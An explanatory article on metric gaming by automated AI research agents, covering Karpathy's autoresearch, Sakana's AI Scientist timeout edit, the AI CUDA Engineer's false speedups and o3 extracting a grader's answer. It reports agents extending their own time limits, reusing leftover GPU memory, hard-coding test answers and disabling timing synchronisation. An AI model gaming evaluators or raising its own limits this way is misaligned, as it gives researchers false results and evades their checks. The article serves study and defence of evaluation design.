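# Metric gaming by automated AI research systems: altered time limits, altered evaluations and false progress

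## How an automated research loop works and where it can be gamed

An automated research system games a metric when it raises a research score, or escapes a limit on the research, without doing the work that the score stands for. These systems, called research agents, are language models that use tools to write experiment code, run it, read the results and try again with little human help. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, drew wide attention to them in 2024 with the AI Scientist, which ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about the results. By 2026 anyone with one powerful graphics processor could leave such an agent working overnight.

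A research agent tries to improve a score, which a program called the evaluator computes for each solution the agent submits. A program called the harness runs the experiments, enforces limits such as a maximum running time, and records the results. The score is a proxy for a goal the researchers cannot measure directly, such as finding a better way to train language models. So an agent can find a solution that scores well without achieving that goal, or it can interfere with the programs that compute the score and track the time.

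### One cycle of autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published a very small version of the loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). *autoresearch* gives an agent the training code for a small language model, in a folder where three files matter. The human writes the instructions in plain English in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and may change anything there, from the architecture to the batch size. `prepare.py` holds the fixed constants, the data preparation and the evaluation function, and the agent must not change it.

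The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*, an independent walkthrough of the code as it stood on 28 March 2026, confirms these rules and sets out the cycle:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the code, and runs the unmodified script once to get a baseline.
2. It edits `train.py` to try one idea and commits the change to git, a program that stores every version of the code.
3. It runs the script, which trains the model for 300 seconds, evaluates it and prints a summary.
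4. It reads the score from the log and adds a row to a results table, marked "keep", "discard" or "crash".
5. If the score improved, the change stays and the next experiment builds on it. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.
6. It starts again with a new idea, and goes on indefinitely without asking a human.

The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts a fixed body of text kept out of its training data. Lower is better. The evaluation function adds up the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy, in units called nats) and converts it:

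bits per byte = total cross-entropy in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

Dividing by bytes keeps the score comparable between models that split text into pieces of different sizes. Every run uses the same text, about 21 million of those pieces from one pinned file.

Karpathy limited each training run to five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding start-up and compilation, so that experiments remain comparable whatever the agent does to the model. Without the limit, an agent could get a better score just by training for longer, without finding a better training recipe. The short runs also allow about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

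*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The test on the larger model is a modest check on the gains, since the agent had not tuned its changes there. Karpathy concluded that an agent swarm could do the same for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

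The weak point is that the agent can edit `train.py`, the file that applies the time limit and reports the score. `train.py` imports the 300-second limit and the evaluation function from the protected file, but it counts the elapsed seconds, decides when to stop, calls the evaluation function and prints the result itself. A separate reading of the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, points out that nothing technical stops the agent from deleting the time check or tampering with the evaluation, and concludes that the written instructions are enough, "at least for this setup and using claude". That conclusion is based on one configuration, and nobody put the agent under pressure to see whether the instructions would hold.

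Other designers have changed which code the agents can edit. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which "the editable recipe does not own the evaluator." The agents still rewrite training code, but in one of the three test environments, a protected program extracts the score from the log. Like autoresearch, that environment builds on Karpathy's nanochat code.

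### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The problem is older than language-model agents. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

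The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

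Reward hacking is the same behaviour described in terms of a reward or score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. Many researchers now apply it to all cheating on scored tasks, even when the agent is not in training. Metric gaming is a narrower term for specification gaming aimed at a research score or at the limits under which the harness measures it.

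Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, underlies all of these. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as saying that a measure that someone optimises as a target stops tracking what it was designed to measure. A research loop optimises its measure hundreds of times in a row, usually with nobody watching.

Applying the definitions requires a hard judgement, because an unexpected solution can also be a brilliant one. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the surprise of human experts and which helped it win. They concede that no objective method separates the two. The distinction depends on what the designer intended, which designers often have not written down.

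### The formal picture

Let x be the solution the agent submits (in autoresearch, the training recipe), V(x) its true value and C(x) its true cost. The researchers want the agent to

maximise V(x) subject to C(x) ≤ B.

No program can read off V(x), so the system they build rewards something else:

maximise S(x, e) subject to c(x, e) ≤ b.

Here S is the score, c is the measured cost, e is the evaluation settings (the test data, scoring code, clock and so on), and b is the limit that the harness actually enforces. The researchers start with e = e₀ and b = B, and they expect both to stay there. If the agent can write to e or b, its problem becomes choosing x, e and b together, and the easiest solution may leave x unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that every task specification has some physical form, such as a file on a computer, so an agent's actions can affect it. They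 wrote that designers tend to assume otherwise, and they call interference with the specification reward tampering.

Locking e and b does not make the score trustworthy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, an imperfect proxy can meet this condition only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward gives an optimiser nothing to learn from. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on choosing the score cleverly, though it does not imply that every optimiser will find policies that raise the score while lowering the true reward.

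A later definition is closer to engineering practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures reward hacking against a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of doing the task. In its traffic example, self-driving cars told to raise average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps stand still. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward falls below what typical human driving achieves.

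Research scores fit both definitions awkwardly, since in metric gaming V(x) need not fall at all. A model that trained for ten minutes under a five-minute limit may well be a better model. What fails is the comparison with the five-minute models, and with it the claim that the recipe improved. It helps to split a reported gain into parts. Put V and S on the same scale and write the score under the original settings as

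S(x, e₀) = V(x) + L(x) + ε,

where L(x) is whatever the solution gains from peculiarities of the evaluation (stored test answers, for instance) and ε is the chance error of a single run. If the agent goes from x₀ to x₁ and the settings drift from e₀ to e₁ on the way, the reported gain is

S(x₁, e₁) − S(x₀, e₀) = [V(x₁) − V(x₀)] + [L(x₁) − L(x₀)] + [ε₁ − ε₀] + [S(x₁, e₁) − S(x₁, e₀)].

Only the first bracket is progress. The budget B separately limits which solutions belong in the comparison. A solution whose true cost C exceeds B should be excluded, but it can get in if the enforced limit b rises above B or if the measured cost c is lower than C.

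### Five routes to a false gain

Each way the equation or the budget can go wrong is a way to game the loop, and autoresearch has a possible example of each. These examples describe what the design allows, not what Karpathy's agent did.

| Route | What goes wrong | What it would look like in autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the limit | b rises above B | `train.py` stops at 600 seconds in place of the imported 300 |
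| Falsifying the measurement | c reads lower than C, or a measured score is false | `train.py` undercounts the seconds it has used |
| Changing the evaluator | e₁ replaces e₀ | `train.py` scores the model on easier text with its own evaluation function |
| Exploiting leaked data | L(x) grows | The model trains on the pinned validation text |
| Selecting lucky results | ε happens to be favourable | The agent keeps a useless change after one good run |

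*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats evaluator tampering and milder faults such as long-windedness as strategies for exploiting one "proxy gap" between the true objective and the proxy. This is a reasonable explanation of why they all occur, but their differences matter more for counting and preventing them. For example, fresh test data exposes memorised answers but does not detect or prevent a doubled time limit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against combining the distinct mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate.

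The routes also differ in whether they break a rule and whether they require intent to cheat. Autoresearch forbids changes to the constants, so an agent that doubled the time budget would be disobeying its instructions. If a project has no such rule and the timeout is in code the agent can edit, the agent might lengthen it as an ordinary repair after a run has ended too early. Any judgment of the AI Scientist's extension of its own timeout in 2024 should consider that possibility.

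Falsified measurements vary more in whether they involve dishonesty. An agent that overwrites a clock reports a false time, whatever its instructions say, but a timer in the wrong place gives the same false reading without any dishonesty. Autoresearch's time budget has a similar weakness because it excludes start-up, so training work that an agent moved into that phase would not count towards the budget.

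Changing the evaluator is usually the clearest violation, because most loops forbid it. It can still happen by accident, when an agent fixes what it takes for a bug in shared code and changes the score. The rule is also unclear when the agent's task is to build the evaluation. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent at Meta to build benchmarks that other models would find difficult. Low scores could mean that a benchmark was hard, but they could also come from broken tasks, a faulty grader or invented source material. An agent optimizing only for low scores could make the tasks impossible. The researchers therefore had a model review each benchmark for feasibility, correctness and other qualities before the agent could build on it.

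An agent can exploit leaked test data without access to the evaluator's code. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a read-only evaluator and asked them to work out which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript. The score was an error measure on which a blank program gets 2.0. Over three runs each, Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers typed directly into the code, largely memorised answers to particular test recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which had an error of about 0.008 because two recordings were inconsistently labelled. Six runs are too few to conclude much about the two products in general, but they show that protecting the evaluator does not stop an agent from hard-coding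 test answers.

A leak can be much less visible than a typed-in answer. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built prediction tasks with leaks planted in the data. In one of them, each value to be predicted has the form

y = β·x + bₑ + noise,

where x is now a list of measured features, β·x is a pattern that a model can learn from them, and bₑ is an offset peculiar to the entity, say the user or device, that the sample came from. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test data. An agent can therefore average an entity's training values and recover the offset without learning anything that would help with a new entity. Doing so may break no stated rule, and a careless analyst might do it in good faith. Prasad and colleagues note that earlier researchers found leaks of this family in winning entries to data-science competitions. Rogero gives a case without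 any agent at all, from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues: image classifiers trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Lucky selection requires the least from the agent because it can happen even when the loop follows every instruction. The "keep" step compares two noisy scores and retains the version with the better one, so the loop can accumulate changes that do nothing but scored better by chance.

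## The AI Scientist's extended time limit

The best-known case of a research agent altering a time limit comes from Sakana AI's AI Scientist. Sakana AI's August 2024 announcement of the system included a short section of "bloopers". In one run, the experiments hit the time limit, and the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another, the agent made its script restart itself endlessly. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from an information-standards organisation, dates the announcement to 13 August and reproduces the opening of the *Ars Technica* report, which led with the attempts to modify code. Some readers took the edits as an early sign of AI systems seeking resources, while others saw them as ordinary debugging.

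### How the agent reached its limit

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a pipeline that turns a small working program into a complete machine-learning paper for less than $15. The researchers supply a template, meaning code for a short experiment together with its baseline results. A template might, for example, train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The pipeline then works as follows:

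1. A language model proposes research ideas that build on the template, and discards any that are too close to published work.
2. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, plans up to five experiments and edits the experiment code, `experiment.py`, to carry out the first.
3. The system runs `experiment.py` with a limit of 7,200 seconds, or two hours.
4. If the run fails or times out, the system sends the error back to Aider, which changes the code and tries again, up to four times.
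5. If the run succeeds, Aider takes notes on the results and moves on to the next experiment.
6. Aider writes a paper from the notes and plots, and another language model reviews it.

The disputed edit happened at step 4. Sakana published a screenshot of it, in which the agent noted that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed either increasing the limit or adding some way to handle timeouts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that the agent changed the limit from two hours to four. Two members of the original AI Scientist team co-wrote it.

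How often this happened is unclear. Sakana's announcement describes a single case, while Lu and colleagues write that the agent tried to extend the limit "in some cases". Neither gives a count, although the system produced hundreds of papers. It is also unclear whether the edit worked. All three accounts describe an attempt, but none reports that an experiment then ran for more than two hours or that its results reached a paper.

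Lu and colleagues describe the time-limit edit in a passage on safe code execution, alongside several other mishaps. In one run, the agent added a system call to the experiment code that relaunched the script, and Python processes multiplied until someone intervened manually. In another, the agent saved a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model, at every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. It also sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries.

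Lu and colleagues blame these outcomes partly on "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the agent's code from the rest of the machine. They recommend running the system in a container (an isolated software environment), blocking internet access except to the paper-search service Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage. But Dharna and colleagues quote the team as having run the code "within a controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 description. The 2024 description is probably more reliable, since Lu and colleagues wrote it closer to the events and would have had little reason to recommend strict sandboxing if they had already used it.

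Sakana's announcement presents sandboxing as a remedy for both bloopers, but it works much better for some of these problems than for others. A storage cap would have stopped the checkpoints, and a container with a limit on processes would have contained the relaunching script. But a container does not protect a time limit set in a file the agent may edit, because the agent can still edit that file inside the container. The limit has to be enforced from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

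### Resource seeking or routine debugging

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took an alarmed view of the incidents in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024). Mowshowitz summarized them as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself" and linked them to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful means, such as money, computing power or their own survival. On this view, the AI Scientist's only goal was to write a paper, but extra resources were useful for that goal. Mowshowitz did not think the system was dangerous, and called the episode a "harmless toy example" that foreshadowed real problems.

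Much of the support for this reading comes from the apparent pattern across incidents. One extended timeout could be a fluke, but an agent that takes extra time, storage and processes seems to have a tendency to acquire resources. The pattern is weaker when the incidents are examined separately, as the LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist did in the replies to Mowshowitz's post.

nostalgebraist attributed the checkpoints to a plain mistake, because storing a copy of the model after every update did nothing to help the agent finish its paper. The prompt probably explains the relaunching script. The version printed by Lu and colleagues reads "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command that starts `experiment.py` and a statement in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. The researchers meant that the harness would run the command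 and that the edited code had to be compatible with it. An agent could easily misread this as an instruction to put the command into the code. That explanation fits the agent's own note, which gave the purpose as starting the next experiment automatically when the current one finished.

In the code that Sakana released, the time limit is in the harness, where the agent cannot change it, and not in `experiment.py`. But the screenshot shows the agent editing lines in `experiment.py` that compare the current time with a variable called `og_t0`. The released templates use the same variable name to record how long things take, but they don't enforce a limit there. nostalgebraist inferred that an earlier template probably had a timeout inside the experiment code. If so, the agent changed a line in the file it had instructions to edit, and Sakana's phrase "modifying its own execution script" is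 misleading.

nostalgebraist also found nothing in the released prompts or code comments that told the agent to leave the timeout alone. The main experiment prompt printed by Lu and colleagues supports this. It covers the number of runs, the baseline results and the format of the command, and never mentions a time limit.

This is a good argument, but it relies on a reconstruction. The screenshots match none of the logs that Sakana released, and nostalgebraist conceded that the lost version of the code might have contained a note against changing the limit. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, does not settle the matter, because it again describes the agent as modifying its own execution scripts and illustrates this with edits that Sakana had already published in 2024.

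Jimmy Koppel reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Scott Alexander quotes Koppel in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, and describes Koppel as the only person Alexander could find who had looked into the case in depth. Koppel argued that Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so if the error is a timeout, removing the timeout is an obvious fix. Alexander concluded that the system had "hacked itself" only in the weakest sense, since it was a coding tool and its programmers had not tried to stop it from changing the code.

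Lu and colleagues' description of the retry loop confirms the mechanism, and another of their observations also supports Koppel. They had forgotten to create the results folder in one of their templates, and the system noticed and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. They list this among the "unexpected positive results" of having few guardrails. A missing folder and a time limit look much alike to an agent that receives an error message and a request to repair the code, since both stop the run and the agent can remove either problem with a small edit.

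Koppel's explanation covers why the agent made the edit, but not whether the edit defeated the purpose of the limit. A timeout can be fixed in at least two ways, and the agent proposed the one the researchers did not want. Another LessWrong commenter compared the agent to a junior engineer who lengthens a timeout to make a failing test pass, probably because the engineer has misunderstood what the test is for. That commenter rejected the talk of deception and resource seeking, but still called the result misaligned, whatever the reason behind it.

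Alexander had a related worry. Most alarming behaviour looks dull once its cause is explained, so people may keep finding new cases dull even as they become more serious. A mundane cause is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is harmless, though this does not make the AI Scientist's edit more sinister than Koppel thought.

### Three questions about the edit

Much of the dispute is about the agent's motives, which the surviving evidence cannot reveal. It is easier to ask whether the limit was part of the task, whether the agent could have known that, and whether the change replaced the work the researchers wanted. The answers differ between the incidents:

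| Edit | Was there a limit in the task? | Could the agent have known? | Did the edit replace the intended work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the timeout | Yes, two hours per experiment | It knew that a limit existed, but no known instruction protected it | Partly: the agent did not speed up the code |
| Relaunching the script | No known limit on processes | Only by reading an ambiguous prompt correctly | No: the edit disrupted the experiment |
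| Saving every checkpoint | No known limit on storage | No | No: the edit only wasted space |

Of the three edits, only the change to the timeout is a serious candidate for metric gaming. The other two used up the researchers' time and storage without bringing the agent closer to finishing an experiment.

The two-hour limit was part of the task in that the researchers wanted experiments to fit within it, but it differs from the fixed five minutes in Karpathy's *autoresearch*. The AI Scientist's limit is a maximum, so an experiment may take ten minutes or 110. Exceeding it uses more computing time than the researchers allowed, but makes a comparison unfair only if the longer run also gets an advantage that the baseline did not have.

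The hardest of the three questions is what the agent could have known. It had received the timeout error, so it had the information that something stopped experiments after 7,200 seconds. As far as anyone has shown, it had no information that this number was fixed, and it was allowed to change the rest of the file. A careful human assistant might have guessed that someone had budgeted two hours and asked before doubling the limit. The pipeline had no step for asking and was set up only to take another edit. Without a rule protecting the limit, the evidence would be the same whether the agent disregarded the limit or didn't recognise it as one.

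Sakana and Lu et al. agree that the agent should have reduced the running time. It could have trained a smaller model, run fewer steps or written more efficient code. Extending the limit avoided that work and left the researchers to accommodate the longer running time. If the edit had succeeded, the experiment would still have run to the end and produced real measurements. That makes it milder than the case of OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which collected points without ever finishing the race.

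The edit fits the pattern of specification gaming, though only weakly. Krakovna and colleagues' definition does not require intent, and nobody supposes that the boat-racing agent meant to cheat. Raising the limit met the retry loop's requirement that the code run without a timeout error, but it did not give the researchers what they wanted, which was code that would finish within two hours.

nostalgebraist's objection that the agent broke no known rule is probably correct, but it does not take the case out of this category. Specification gaming often happens precisely because the designers left a rule out. What the objection changes is where the fault lies. If the timeout was in a file that the agent had instructions to edit, and nobody had said it was special, most of the fault belongs to the design of the pipeline. A sentence in the prompt might have prevented the edit, and nobody has reported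 testing that.

The case is much weaker evidence for the larger claims made about it. The agent stated in its notes that it planned to raise the limit, so it was not hiding what it did. Nothing prevented it from changing the line that set the limit, so it did not break out of anything. A single response to a timeout error also cannot show a general drive to acquire resources. Better evidence would be the agent obtaining extra time or computing power across different tasks, without an error message prompting it.

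### Four hours against two

The more practical danger of an extended limit is that the extra time may improve the score and the agent will then credit its new method. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a baseline language model has trained for two hours and reached a validation loss of 1.50, where lower is better. An agent tries a new method with a longer training run. The run hits the two-hour limit, so the agent raises the limit to four hours and tries again. The second run finishes with a loss of 1.47. The agent reports that its method improves on the baseline by 0.03, or 2%.

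The full picture needs two more measurements, which the agent never made:

| Invented validation loss | After two hours | After four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| New method | 1.52 | 1.47 |

The new method is worse than the baseline at both durations. The reported gain combines the effect of the method with the effect of the additional training:

reported gain = (1.50 − 1.52) + (1.52 − 1.47) = −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03

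The method made the loss 0.02 worse, but two more hours of training improved it by 0.05. The new run exceeded the time limit, so it should never have been included in the comparison.

An unequal comparison can also exaggerate a real improvement. If the new method's loss had been 1.48 after two hours and 1.43 after four, it would have beaten the baseline by 0.02 at either duration, but the agent would have reported a gain of 0.07 by comparing the new method's four-hour result with the baseline's two-hour result. The agent sees only one number for each method, so it cannot tell a harmful change from a useful one. The researcher needs to train the baseline for four hours as well, or the new method for two. Reading the new method's loss halfway through the four-hour run is a rougher check, because many training recipes gradually lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the planned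 end, so a model halfway through a long schedule may look worse than one that has completed a short schedule.

A different problem arises if both methods train for the same number of steps but each step of the new method takes twice as long. The agent might then extend the time limit without giving the new method any extra training steps. The new method's lower loss could be a real improvement per step, but training would take twice as long, and a researcher with a fixed amount of computing time might still do better with the baseline.

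Several features of the AI Scientist made such mistakes likely. The prompt included the baseline results and a note that the agent did not need to rerun the baseline, so an agent that lengthened its own run would be comparing its result with a stored one from the original settings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few experiments per idea, the system had difficulty controlling for running time, computation or the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), and that this "often leads to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions". The agent could also get an unfair advantage without breaking the limit. If a baseline finishes in a few minutes, a new method can train for many times as long and still stay under two hours.

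There is no public evidence that the extended timeout itself produced a false result, but the system's papers contain suspected examples of such results. In one, the agent added a component called a style adapter to each layer of a language model and reported strong results. Lu and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because it made the model larger. They also found that a few of the agent's language-modelling ideas "effectively cheat" by leaking information about the text that the model was supposed to predict. These leaks got far less attention than the timeout, though they are a clearer example of false progress because they inflated the measured score.

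### What later versions changed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system with a rebuilt experimental part. This version writes its own experiment code without a template from a human. It explores many variants at once in a tree, where each node holds one script, its results and any error. Each experiment has a one-hour limit.

The first version worked in a straight line, so a timed-out experiment went back to Aider for repair. With the tree, the second version marks a failed script as "buggy" and can either return to debug it or develop a different branch. Being able to leave a slow experiment may make the system less likely to tamper with a time limit. But when it debugs a script, it still works from the stored error message, so the basic situation Koppel described can recur. Another feature could make tampering more likely. If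 experiments in the main research stage finish much sooner than the time allows, the system suggests making them more complex, which moves them closer to the limit.

Yamada and colleagues also made the comparisons more careful. The second version tunes the baseline before testing the main idea, so that a new method does not win merely because the baseline had poor settings. At the end of each stage, it repeats the best experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and reports the mean and standard deviation, which helps to expose lucky results. Repeating runs would not correct the unequal comparison above, because it would only confirm that four hours of training gives a lower loss than two.

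The team's March 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), covers both versions of the system. The version with templates keeps the 7,200-second limit and four repair attempts, and the version without templates keeps the one-hour limit. The main text and methods section do not discuss the 2024 timeout edit or specify whether the agent can change the code that enforces either limit.

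Sakana may have already made the most relevant repair when it released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024. If nostalgebraist's reconstruction is right, Sakana had by then moved the timeout out of the experiment code and into the harness. An agent running that release could still write a longer limit into `experiment.py`, but the harness would stop the experiment after two hours anyway.

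## False speedups: how measurements of running time go wrong

The AI Scientist had a time limit on each experiment. When the research task is to make software faster, running time is instead the score, and a measurement that is too low can be mistaken for a real speedup. Much of this research concerns GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). AI models run the same kernels repeatedly, so faster kernels save money and electricity, and several groups have used agents to write them.

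Developers usually compare a new kernel with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library:

speedup = t_ref ÷ t_new

Here t_ref is the running time of the PyTorch reference and t_new that of the new kernel. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 2, the speedup is 1.5. A result below 1 is a slowdown. The ratio means nothing if the new kernel gives the wrong answer, so the evaluator runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs, y_new and y_ref. Different kernels round numbers slightly differently, so a typical evaluator accepts an output if every number in it satisfies

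|y_new − y_ref| ≤ τ + τ × |y_ref|

where the tolerance τ might be 0.001.

A speedup can be false because the new code's measured time, t_new, is too low, because a wrong answer passes the comparison, or because the reference is needlessly slow. A slow reference can make a speedup misleading even if the agent doesn't cheat.

### Reading the clock too early

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The computer's main processor puts a kernel in a stream and moves on without waiting for the result. Suppose the baseline takes 3 milliseconds to run and a new kernel takes 2, a speedup of 1.5. If queuing the new kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds and the program reads the clock right afterwards, it will record only that time and calculate a speedup of 300. To prevent this, the harness has to synchronise, which means making the main processor wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock.

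Many harnesses instead use events in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The harness puts one marker, called an event, in a stream before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records the time as it reaches each one. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran each kernel three times to warm up the processor, then timed it ten times with events and took the mean.

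GPU timing events measure only work on the stream that contains them. If a kernel moves its work to a second stream and returns immediately, almost no time passes between the events. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this by timing a whole application from a separate process. Work on the second stream then either adds to the total time or is unfinished when the next step needs it, which makes the output wrong.

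Using several streams is also a legitimate way to speed up a program. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excluded 17 model-written solutions because they used streams and the harness could not time them properly. METR did not accuse the models of cheating in those cases. It also removed one result that was "way too fast". The kernel had apparently picked up the right answer from memory that the reference had just used. A much more prominent project had the same kind of problem six days later.

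### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that it said could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel and a test harness checks the result against the reference. The system then improves the kernel over several rounds, in a process modelled on evolution. In each round the models propose four variants, the harness tests and times them, and up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, go into the prompt for the next round. The team ran the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford.

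On the project page, Lange and colleagues highlighted the best kernels, with speedups of 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times. The extreme results are the obvious place to start checking, although such a gap between the best results and the typical one doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

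An outside user of the social network X, @main_horse, timed one published kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times. The kernel ran three times slower than PyTorch, so the claim was too high by a factor of about 450.

Sakana traced the problem to what it called a memory exploit in the evaluation code. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. That matches a pattern which KernelBench's developers later described, and which typically works like this:

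1. The harness runs the PyTorch reference, which writes the correct output to a block of GPU memory.
2. The program releases the block for reuse, but the numbers stay in it.
3. The new kernel requests memory for its own output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel does no computation and returns the block as it is.
5. The evaluator finds the right numbers there and passes the kernel.

Nobody has shown that the language models planned this. Evolutionary search can find such a flaw by accident. A kernel that skips a calculation because of an ordinary bug will be very fast, and if it also passes the comparison, the search keeps it and gives it to the models as a good example.

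Lange and colleagues had some warning, since they cite METR's study and mention that METR had removed trivial and abnormal tasks from KernelBench. The team kept all the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's own and relied on sanity checks of their best kernels, but these checks were evidently too weak.

By 24 February Sakana had issued a statement, which Halfacree quotes, admitting that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could also find other exploits in the tasks. The amended technical report says the system avoided the check in "a small percentage of cases", but neither source gives a count. Sakana apologised to its readers, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told *Nikkei Asia* that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's headline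 summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

The summary of the amended report cites new speedups of at least 50 times for fused 3D convolutions and for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. In September 2025 the team published its revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents one kernel of each kind as an example of cheating.

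The diagonal-matrix kernel computes the right answer and had a measured speedup of 51. A diagonal matrix contains only zeros away from its main diagonal, so multiplying by it just rescales each row of the other matrix. This takes N × M multiplications for an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M second matrix. The PyTorch reference performed a full matrix multiplication, including the zeros, which takes about 2N²M operations. A programmer could have removed most of that waste within PyTorch. Calling the kernel a cheat is harsh, since it did what the task asked, but the speedup was mostly due to the inefficient reference.

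The convolution kernel's measured speedup of 124 came from exploiting a flaw in the task. The task applies a long calculation to the input, averages the result down to a single value at each position, and then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the final output is the same whatever the input. The kernel's code still contains the loops for the convolution, but it discards their result and writes the constant. The output is correct for every input, but the speedup is not evidence of better engineering.

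With a newer version of the system, Lange and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49, which is within the range Ha had given. If these are ordinary averages, a single kernel with a speedup of 124 adds about 0.6 to the average for 200 tasks.

The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 reflects more than cheating. The team excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, many of them only because a language model judged the reference inefficient. It excluded others because comparing outputs could not show whether a kernel was correct. For instance, if all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

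The team also built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input sizes and starting conditions. On this benchmark, the system reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on the forward pass, which calculates a model's output. Gains were smaller on the backward pass, which computes the adjustments needed in training. Some of the faster kernels lost some of their advantage on input sizes for which the system had not tuned them. Speedups of this size are still useful, but they are far below 100 times.

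### OpenAI's o3 and the grader's answer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, includes transcripts of behavior that is much harder to explain as an accident than a reused block of memory. The transcripts come from tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on software and AI research tasks.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel in Triton, a language for GPU programming. The scoring system computed the correct answer and compared o3's output with it. o3's program searched the scoring system's running code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled synchronisation, so the scoring system read the clock without waiting for the GPU to finish. The output was correct and the measured time was close to zero.

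The submission also contained a genuine kernel, which would run whenever the program could not find a ready-made answer. Someone who used the code outside the test might have noticed nothing wrong with its results, because only the reported speed was false.

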